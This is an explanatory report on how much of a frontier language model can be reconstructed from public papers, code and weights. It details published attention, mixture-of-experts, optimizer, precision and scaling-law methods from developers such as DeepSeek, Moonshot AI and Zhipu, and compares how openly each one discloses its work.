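# How much of a frontier AI model can be built from published research

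## The parts of a frontier model and the degrees of openness

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating this to produce answers, essays and working computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable large language models at a given date. A handful of companies build frontier models or come close: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. They differ a good deal in what they let outsiders see.

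The strongest models are closed. People use them through the developer's service, and the developer publishes neither the methods nor the weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Fully open models, which are much rarer, also come with their training data, code and training records.

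There is a large open literature of papers, technical reports, code and model files, but a few companies disclose little. How much of a frontier model could a competent newcomer build from what is public? How quickly does the rest become public? What advantage does a developer gain from the part that stays secret?

### What a Transformer does

Today's frontier models descend from the Transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the basic 2017 version), and a stack of layers refines the vectors step by step.

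Every layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. From each token's vector the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens by taking dot products, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. In matrix form:

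Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in each key. Dot products tend to grow with d, so dividing by √d keeps a few large scores from dominating the rest and stalling learning. The model runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel. In the translation model, some heads linked the verb "making" to the words "more difficult" later in the sentence. A model that generates text can use only earlier tokens, so a mask blocks attention to later ones.

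The layer's other component is a small feed-forward network, which transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Older recurrent networks read text in order, so each step had to wait for the one before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, gives this as a main reason for the switch to Transformers, which can process all positions of a training text at once and so suit machines with thousands of chips. However, attention compares every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work.

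### The layers of work behind a model

Everything above describes a model's architecture, which includes the number of layers, their width and the kind of attention. A frontier model needs at least five other kinds of work. The contents page of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, gives a fair idea of the proportions. The report devotes about nine pages to architecture and the optimizer, about nine more to computing infrastructure, and the rest to data, training and evaluation.

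The optimizer is the procedure that changes the parameters during training. After each batch of text, it adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would improve the model's predictions. The learning rate sets the size of these adjustments, and a poor choice makes training too slow or unstable.

Pretraining data is the text the model learns from, and most of the work is in choosing it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3. The company started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and kept 570 gigabytes. It filtered the text for similarity to known good sources, removed near-duplicates, and added books and Wikipedia.

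Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model predicts the next token throughout that corpus. Developers track progress using the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. This stage takes most of the computing budget, so developers can't try many options at full size. For the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi chose the learning rates and data mixture beforehand by extrapolating from small experiments. The team then trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, followed by another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text that taught it to handle long documents.

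Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. It combines fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker or judge scores the attempt, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. The K2 team trained five specialist models this way, for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following, then merged their parameters into one model.

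Infrastructure is the software that spreads training across many chips, recovers from failures, and later serves the model to users at an affordable cost.

Architecture gets most of the attention in popular accounts, but it is probably the easiest of these layers to copy. GPT-3 used GPT-2's architecture with one change to the attention pattern. Brown and colleagues mainly changed the size of the model and the amount and variety of text. The K2 team took the depth, width and attention layout of three of its models from Alibaba's published Qwen3 series, but it still had to assemble a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, roughly 10 trillion of them machine-generated. The recipe is the full set of choices, including settings, data mixture, schedules and order of stages, and a newcomer needs nearly all of it.

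### Compute, efficiency and two ways around the written record

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation for Transformers is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, therefore took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 14,000 times what Vaswani and colleagues reported for their larger translation model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, excluding the operations for attention.

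Compute efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute. Moonshot AI (cited as Kimi, 2026) reports that its Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the earlier K2, so K3 should need about 40% of the compute to reach the same capability. The company measured this itself, and the figure combines the effects of the new architecture and "refined training and data recipes", so the contribution of each is unknown.

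Capability can also spread without publication through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets a developer gain some of a rival's capability without learning how the rival trained its model. Developers also routinely distill their own models, as DeepSeek does to combine its specialist models into one. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has distilled a rival's model or its own. The news site The Decoder noted in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) that K3 did well on popular benchmarks and much worse on independent tests of hacking and mathematics, and took this as a possible sign of distillation. This evidence is weak, since a different choice of training data could leave the same gaps.

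Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to write down, so it can stay private even when everything else has been published. DeepSeek's engineers ran into sudden jumps in the loss while training their V4 models, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. They eventually found two fixes and published them in *DeepSeek-V4*, but acknowledged that they didn't fully understand the theory behind why they work. Anyone can now apply these fixes, but it is much harder to pass on the experience of tracing the problem to its source and trying remedies that failed. The next model will probably have new problems that the published fixes don't solve.

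### A ladder of availability

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed through paid online access to downloadable and fully open. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a release and sorts models into three classes. It also separates completeness (what the developer hands over) from openness (whether the licence lets people use it freely). Both schemes grade a whole model or release. Grading each technique separately, on a ladder of six rungs, is more useful for judging what a rival could rebuild.

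At rung 1, the idea is public. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The report gives the form of the curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants. It does not explain the methods that made small runs such reliable predictors.

At rung 2, the settings are public too. For example, Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's data mixture, which was 60% filtered web text, 22% pages that people had linked to, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% Wikipedia. They also published the number of times the model trained on each source.

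At rung 3, working code is public, so readers can see the many small decisions that a paper leaves out. The 2017 Transformer paper, for example, ends with a link to the code used to train and test its models.

A technique reaches rung 4 when a large model is known to use it. For example, DeepSeek trained most of the parameters of its V4 models with Muon, a published optimizer. This rung matters because methods that help small models can fail in large ones. When DeepSeek tried a published design for the connections between layers, training often became unstable once many layers were stacked, so it had to modify the design before using it.

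At rung 5, the weights are public. Kimi's model card for K3 lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 expert subnetworks. Anyone can download the files, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, examine its components or train it further. The files don't list the texts the model was trained on.

At rung 6, the data and full training records are public. The *K2-Horizon* release includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 saved states from different moments of training, the logs of 58 runs and the code. For the later stages, the team released the programs that regenerate the data.

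Developers do not always follow this order, and they can be very open about single components while disclosing little of the recipe as a whole. OpenAI published GPT-3's data mixture but kept the weights, while DeepSeek released V4's weights but not its data mixture. The V4 report gives the peak learning rate (2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for the larger model), the batch size and the number of experts in every layer. Its section on data construction fits on one page. It mentions more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but gives no proportions. Someone trying to rebuild the model would have the full architecture but would have to devise the corpus themselves.

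This is typical of open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. The vocabulary partly hides this problem. For instance, *Open and Closed* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, counts a model as "fully open" if it has an approved open-source licence, whether or not its data is released.

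### How disclosure changed

Secrecy was hardly an issue in 2017, when a university group could repeat the work in "Attention Is All You Need". Vaswani and colleagues used standard public translation datasets, published their optimizer settings and learning-rate formula, and reported that the larger model took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors.

By 2020 most researchers could not afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, but OpenAI still described GPT-3 in detail. The paper lists the layers, widths, batch sizes and learning rates of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also reported that a filtering bug had left some test questions in the training data, and that retraining would have cost too much.

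OpenAI broke with earlier practice in March 2023, when it published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* with few details of how the model was built. The report describes GPT-4 as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then refined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers steer the training. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", OpenAI withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. It said it planned to give further details to selected third parties, who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

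Detailed reports began to appear again in late 2024, mostly from China. DeepSeek described its V3 model at length that December, and the V4 report refers readers to the V3 report for any details it leaves out. Moonshot AI released the K3 weights with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code. In RedMonk's survey, all 17 Chinese models had downloadable weights, while 64% of the 42 American models were closed.

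Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that the average had dropped from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index itself, because the 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, which is otherwise fairly transparent, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, although they offer downloadable weights. The index also covers usage data and economic impact, among other things, so a company can score poorly and still publish its layer counts and learning rates, as DeepSeek does.

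## Published architecture and pretraining methods

Architecture and pretraining settings are the best-documented parts of open-weight models. According to Kimi's model card, Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, *GLM-5*, 2026). Like DeepSeek-V4, both are still Transformers. Most of their changes to the 2017 design either make processing long texts more efficient or keep very large training runs stable.

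### The memory cost of attention

A model uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens to generate each new one. It stores them in a key-value cache because recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of work. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up scarce memory on the chips.

The sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) show how large it would get with ordinary attention. V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads per layer, and each head works with keys and values of 128 numbers. For each token, the cache would hold:

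2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer

32,768 × 61 ≈ 2.0 million numbers in all

At two bytes per number, that is 4 megabytes per token, or 400 gigabytes for a document of 100,000 tokens.

Grouped-query attention, which Ainslie and colleagues published in 2023, lets several heads share one set of keys and values. With eight sets instead of 128, V3 would store 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, or about 250 kilobytes per token across all layers.

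DeepSeek went further with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it published in 2024. A trained matrix shrinks each token's vector to a latent vector of 512 numbers, which the model stores instead of full keys and values. Other matrices can expand the latent vector into keys and values for every head, but the model can avoid most of this work. If a matrix W expands the latent vector c into a key, then q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c, so the model can transform the query once and compare it with the stored latent vectors. The usual way of encoding position would prevent this, so MLA stores another 64 numbers per token for position alone.

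That makes 576 numbers per token in each layer and 35,136 across all layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token. Ordinary attention would take 57 times as much memory, and grouped-query attention with eight sets would take 3.6 times as much. The 100,000-token document now takes 7 gigabytes.

Saving this memory requires some extra arithmetic, because the model compares vectors of 576 numbers instead of 128. Zhipu's team noted that DeepSeek had chosen V3's number of heads to suit the H800 chip. For GLM-5, they cut the number of heads by a third and widened each one from 192 to 256 numbers, which reduces the computation needed for generation and leaves the computation for training unchanged.

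### Sparse attention

MLA shrinks each cache entry, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), the only change to the architecture in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), restricts the full comparison to a small selection. A component called the lightning indexer first gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

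The queries q and keys k are small vectors used only for this scoring. The weights w set how much each indexer head counts, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The model then applies normal attention to the highest-scoring tokens. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) shows that the indexer's computation still grows with the square of the text's length. This matters little because the indexer's vectors are so small. The main attention's computation grows only in proportion to the length.

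A developer can add DSA to a finished model. Zhipu's team warmed up the indexer for 1,000 steps and then trained GLM-5 on another 20 billion tokens, while DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion. *GLM-5* describes the method as "lossless by construction", which is too strong because the indexer can miss a token that matters. In Zhipu's own tests on 128,000-token texts, the score rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, where the answer depends on several passages.

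*DeepSeek-V4* adds compression across tokens, alternating two kinds of layer. Compressed Sparse Attention uses learned weights to merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one, and an indexer then selects some of the merged entries for each query (1,024 in the Pro model). Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the merged entries. Every layer also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most. In a text of a million tokens, a sparse layer selects from 250,000 merged entries, while a heavily compressed layer reads about 7,800. At that length, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's.

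In September 2026 DeepSeek simplified this design in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. Layers now share their caches. Only four of the 40 layers compute a cache for the whole text, and the others reuse it, apart from two that read only nearby tokens. DeepSeek gives the size of this cache as 890 bytes per token, and a reader can reconstruct the figure from the published settings. One entry has 512 numbers of four bits each (256 bytes) and 32 one-byte scaling factors. The indexer's key adds 128 four-bit numbers (64 bytes) and, in the standard format that DeepSeek uses for it, four more scaling factors. That makes 356 bytes. Three of the four layers keep one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth keeps one for every token:

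356 × (3 × ½ + 1) = 890

The same model needs less computation to read a prompt. The upper 20 layers take their long-range cache from the output of the lower 20, so most of the prompt skips the upper half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token for reading and 16 billion for writing. DeepSeek credits the basic idea to YOCO, a design that Sun and colleagues published in 2024.

A smaller problem comes from the softmax, which forces each head's weights to add up to one. Even when no token is relevant, the head's attention has to go somewhere, often to the first token. DeepSeek-V4 adds a trained number to the softmax's denominator, so a head's weights can add up to almost zero. Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied the output of attention by gates between zero and one. According to *Gated Sparse Attention*, this cut the share of attention on the first token from 47% to under 5%,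 and Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next. Kimi K3 also has gates on its MLA layers.

### Attention with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. Each head keeps a single matrix, and every new token updates it. In the simplest version the model only ever adds to the matrix. It can't overwrite anything, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives this as the reason why plain linear attention is less accurate. Later designs added a rule for replacing old content, known as the delta rule, and a way to forget. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Moonshot AI introduced in *Kimi Linear* in 2025, combines them:

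Sₜ = (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Here S is the memory matrix, and k and v are the new token's key and value. The vector α first fades each channel of the memory at its own rate. The term in brackets then removes some of what the memory held under the key k, and the last term writes the new value in its place. The number β sets the strength of the update. To read from the memory, the model multiplies the matrix by a query. KDA's predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, used one forgetting rate for each whole head, so it could not keep some channels while clearing others.

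According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head's matrix in K3 has 128 rows and 128 columns. With 96 heads, a layer stores about 1.6 million numbers, however long the text is. An MLA cache with V3's 576 numbers per token reaches that size after roughly 2,700 tokens, so KDA saves memory only on longer texts, and the saving grows with length.

A fixed memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so K3 also has MLA layers, which keep a full cache. The model repeats a pattern of three KDA layers and one MLA layer 23 times and ends with one more MLA layer, for a total of 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. Moonshot changed only the MLA layers in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Sebastian Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that those 24 layers now use DSA and read at most 2,048 selected positions per query.

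### Mixture-of-experts layers

A model with more parameters can store more knowledge, but each parameter used to process a token adds computation. Mixture-of-experts layers let a model have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token. They replace the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Google researchers had built very large models this way by 2020 (GShard, Lepikhin et al.).

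DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, uses many narrow experts plus at least one shared expert that processes every token. In V4-Pro, each layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert. The router scores each routed expert for the token, and the layer runs the six highest-scoring ones along with the shared expert. It then adds up the outputs, weighting the routed experts by their scores. The first three layers skip the scoring and assign experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity.

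Left alone, a router tends to overuse a few experts, which leaves others untrained and some chips idle. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text. In 2024, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek published an alternative in which the router adds a small correction to each expert's score when it chooses experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the software lowers the correction for overused experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek publishes the size of each adjustment (0.001) and the weight of the small imbalance penalty it still uses (0.0001). V4.1-Flash keeps separate corrections for text and images, because the total load can be even while one expert gets nearly all the images.

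K3 has 896 routed experts per layer, uses 16 of them for each token, and adds two shared experts. To make so many experts practical, the model compresses each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the routed experts process it, then expands their combined output. The shared experts work at full width, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Raschka traces this latent-expert design to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has essentially the same one. Based on the details in the model card, each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or about 33 million parameters. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Full-width routed experts would make the model about twice as large.

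Kimi describes a balancing method, Quantile Balancing, that assigns experts based on the distribution of router scores and has no step size to tune.

DeepSeek's engineers traced the sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They used two fixes. The first chooses experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer affect each other at every step. This slows training by about 20% while it is active, so the software turns it on only after a jump and later turns it off. The second caps certain values inside the experts at 10.

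### Position and long texts

Attention by itself ignores word order. Rotary position embedding, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021, rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key then depends on the distance between the two tokens, not their absolute positions. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 of the 512 numbers in each query and key. Because its cache entries serve as both keys and values, the rotation would also put absolute positions into the output, so the model applies a reverse rotation to remove them.

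K3 has no position encoding. Its KDA layers process tokens in order and gradually discard earlier information, which gives the model information about token order. Raschka believes K3 is the first model near the frontier to work entirely without position encoding.

Developers usually train on short sequences first, because long ones take more compute. DeepSeek's V4 started at about 4,000 tokens and moved to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million. The smaller V4 model used ordinary dense attention for the first trillion tokens before switching to sparse attention. DeepSeek dropped the dense-attention warm-up in V4.1-Flash, which used sparse attention and 64,000-token sequences from the start. That model moved to million-token sequences after 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens.

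### Normalization and the connections between layers

Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, which carries information from the first layer to the last. A normalization step rescales the total before each layer uses it. Most current models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich published in 2019. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a trained scale factor.

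The running total grows as layers add to it, so the share of any one layer shrinks. Moonshot's researchers call this dilution. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replace the plain sum with a weighted one. *Depth Memory* (2026), a later paper that builds on the method, gives the input to layer l as

aₗ = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ vᵢ, with αₗ,ᵢ proportional to exp(qₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

where v₀ is the token's initial vector, the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers, and qₗ is a trained query that belongs to the layer. In effect the layer uses attention to look back through the network, where normal attention looks back through the text. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model with 48 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and reported gains on every task they evaluated. Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so they also offer a version that sums the layers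 within a block and applies the weights to whole blocks.

K3 and the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which come from different developers, both use Attention Residuals. The AliceAI team put eight layers in each block, counting attention and expert layers separately. It also worked out which intermediate results to save during training and which to recompute, because a naive implementation of the full method would have tripled the memory needed to store them.

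DeepSeek took another route. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, widen the running total into several parallel streams. V4 has four:

Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + Cₗ F(AₗXₗ)

The matrix A blends the streams X into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with each other. Multiplying successively by dozens of unrestricted B matrices can make the signal grow uncontrollably, which explains the instability that DeepSeek ran into with the original design. Xie and colleagues (2026) fixed this by requiring the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one. Such matrices never enlarge the signal, and neither do their products. To enforce the rule, the software makes all entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

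### Optimizers

For years nearly every large language model used Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, or its variant AdamW. Adam updates each parameter separately, dividing a running average of its gradient (which indicates the direction of improvement) by the square root of a running average of the gradient's square.

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each. In the raw update a few directions tend to be far stronger than the rest. Muon replaces the update with UVᵀ, which gives them all equal strength. Finding U and V exactly would be slow, so it repeats a cheap formula that only multiplies matrices:

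M ← aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

DeepSeek-V4 runs this ten times. The first eight rounds use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which quickly bring the strengths near one, and the last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which stabilize them there. DeepSeek then rescales the result so that learning rates chosen for AdamW still work. It uses AdamW itself for a minority of the parameters, such as those of the normalization steps.

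When Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, the dot products between queries and keys grew without limit, which risked destabilizing training. *Kimi K2* (2025) adds a fix called QK-Clip to Muon and names the combination MuonClip. After each update, QK-Clip checks the largest dot product S in each head. If S exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key weights each by √(τ/S), which brings S down to τ (jianyuh, *Read on Kimi-K2*, 2025).

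DeepSeek-V4 solves the same problem without clipping by normalizing queries and keys just before comparing them. Zhipu found that MLA with plain Muon did worse than grouped-query attention, scoring 48.9 against 53.3 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Applying Muon to each head's weights separately raised the score to 51.8 and also kept the dot products stable without clipping. K3 and V4.1-Flash also apply Muon to each head separately.

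### Low-precision numbers

Developers used to train models mostly with 16-bit numbers. Eight-bit numbers take up half the memory and let chips calculate faster, but their rounding errors can build up over a long training run. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in an eight-bit format, FP8. The V3 report describes which operations used FP8, how the engineers limited the errors, and how the results compared with 16-bit training.

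Four-bit numbers have only 16 possible values, so a group of them shares a scaling factor. Rouhani and colleagues described a standard family of formats that work this way in 2023. Developers mostly introduce four-bit numbers late in training, through quantization-aware training, which trains the model with rounded numbers so that rounding reduces its accuracy less. K3 used four-bit weights from the start of post-training, and V4 did the same for its routed experts.

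V4.1-Flash also stores its main cache in four bits. DeepSeek left out an extra scaling factor that Nvidia's version of the format has, and the report gives the calculation behind this choice. Without that factor, the format can still represent values up to 448 × 6 = 2,688. Normalization keeps the cached values below about √512 ≈ 22.6, and the largest DeepSeek saw in training was around 10.

### Predicting several tokens at once

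Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024 pretraining models to predict later tokens as well as the next one, and DeepSeek adopted a form of this in V3. A small extra module predicts the token after the next one, and its loss is added to the training objective. In V4, DeepSeek weighted this loss at 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 near the end.

After training, the module can quickly draft the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. V3's module was trained to predict only one step further ahead, so later drafts are less reliable. For GLM-5, Zhipu trained three prediction steps with shared parameters. On Zhipu's private prompts, GLM-5 averaged 2.76 tokens per pass, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

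DeepSeek pretrains V4.1-Flash without the module, then trains a separate drafting network, DSpark, while keeping the main model fixed. DSpark proposes five tokens at a time and estimates how likely the main model is to accept each one, so that a busy server can check fewer of them.

V4.1-Flash also adds Engram, a set of large lookup tables for short phrases. The last two, three or four tokens determine which entries the model fetches, and trained gates control how much of them it uses. The tables contain 196 billion parameters on top of the 552 billion, but they add very little computation because the model reads only a few entries per token.

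### Scaling laws

Before a large run, developers have to decide how to divide their compute between a bigger model and more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 trained hundreds of models and fitted their loss with

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Combined with the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the formula gives the best N and D for any budget, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Current developers train on far more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro saw about 670 tokens for every parameter it uses per token. The comparison is loose, because Chinchilla's models had no experts, but a smaller model trained for longer is also cheaper to run once it has users.

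Public research has extended scaling laws to newer designs. In 2024, Krajewski and colleagues published one for models with many narrow experts, and *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) continues that work. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes a way to scale a model's settings with its width. In its experiments, the best learning rate stayed mostly the same as the models widened, so a developer could find it using a small model.

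The general method for fitting scaling laws is public, but each fit depends on the developer's own data and architecture. Moonshot used a scaling-law analysis to decide how many experts K2 should have. DeepSeek says it tested its V4.1-Flash data on a "scaling ladder" of model sizes, but its description of the data includes no curves from these tests.

### The inventory

The table lists the main components. The last column covers what developers have published about each one, leaving aside the weights themselves.

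| Component | Purpose | Origin | Large model that uses it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Smaller cache | Ainslie and colleagues, 2023 | GLM-9B | Everything needed |
| Multi-head latent attention | Smaller cache | DeepSeek, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5, Kimi K3 | Equations, sizes, code |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Fewer comparisons | DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Equations, code, conversion steps |
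| Compressed attention | Fewer cache entries | DeepSeek, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Equations, sizes, code; part of the schedule missing |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Memory of fixed size | Moonshot AI, 2025 | Kimi K3 | Equations, layer pattern, code |
| Narrow and shared experts | More parameters at the same cost | Dai and colleagues, 2024 | DeepSeek-V4 | Equations, sizes, code |
| Balancing by score correction | Even use of experts | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | DeepSeek-V4 | Rule and step size |
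| Latent experts | Cheaper experts | Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 | Design and sizes |
| Rotary position embedding | Word order | Su and colleagues, 2021 | DeepSeek-V4 | Everything needed |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Better flow between layers | Xie and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Equations and settings |
| Attention Residuals | Less dilution | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Equations and block design |
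| Muon | Faster, more stable training | Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 | Full algorithm and constants |
| QK-Clip | Stable attention scores | Moonshot AI, 2025 | Kimi K2 | Rule |
| Eight- and four-bit numbers | Less memory, faster arithmetic | Several; FP8 training in DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 | Formats and where they apply |
| Multi-token prediction | Richer training, faster output | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 | Design and loss weights |
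| Scaling laws | Choice of size and data | DeepMind and others | Kimi K2 | Method; few developers' own fits |

### What a reader could specify

A competent engineer with these reports could write the code for nearly every block of DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3 and fill in the right sizes. DeepSeek points readers to its published code where the prose is ambiguous.

The published training schedules have small gaps. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the Flash model's final batch size, 75.5 million tokens, but describes the starting size only as "a small size". It also describes the Pro model's dense-attention stage as "longer" than Flash's without giving the length. The V4.1-Flash report is more exact. The batch size stays at 100.6 million tokens throughout, and the learning rate holds at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ until 28 trillion tokens, then falls to a tenth of that by 40 trillion. An engineer could probably fill gaps like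 V4's with a few trial runs.

The reasons for the settings are much harder to recover. DeepSeek merged tokens in groups of 4 and 128 in V4, then in pairs or not at all in V4.1-Flash, but a reader can't tell how many other ratios it tried or how well they worked. It reports that Muon works better when applied head by head, and that one simplification of the hyper-connections reduces performance negligibly, but gives no scores with either claim. Someone copying the model exactly doesn't need this information, but a developer with different chips, budget or data has to choose new values, and the failed runs would be very useful for that.

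Some reports describe designs that the lab tested and rejected. Nain notes in *Kimi K2* that Moonshot tried doubling K2's attention heads, saw only a modest improvement and kept 64. Zhipu published a comparison of attention methods it had rejected for GLM-5. It replaced full attention in half the layers of a 9-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on 190 billion more tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the original model scored 75.3 at 128,000 tokens. Alternating full-attention layers with layers that read only nearby tokens lowered the score to 44.9. Using a search to choose which layers read only nearby tokens gave 69.6, and Gated DeltaNet, the forerunner of KDA, gave 64.0.

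These results would save a newcomer some expensive experiments, but they apply to a small model that had learned to rely on full attention. Moonshot trained its models with KDA from the start and reported in *Kimi Linear* that the hybrid beat full attention on short and long texts. Zhipu later changed its approach and, according to Raschka, used KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash.

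## Published data, post-training and infrastructure methods

Rebuilding DeepSeek-V4's layers from the published equations produces an untrained network. Making it useful takes a training corpus, a large set of post-training tasks, and software that keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. Most open-weight developers write far less about these than about architecture. The most detailed accounts come from a few fully open projects, which train much smaller models.

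### From web crawl to corpus

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls. Developers extract the text from each page, remove junk, unwanted languages and near-duplicates, score the rest for quality, and add code, books and papers. Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published this whole procedure in 2024 along with FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token corpus it produced.

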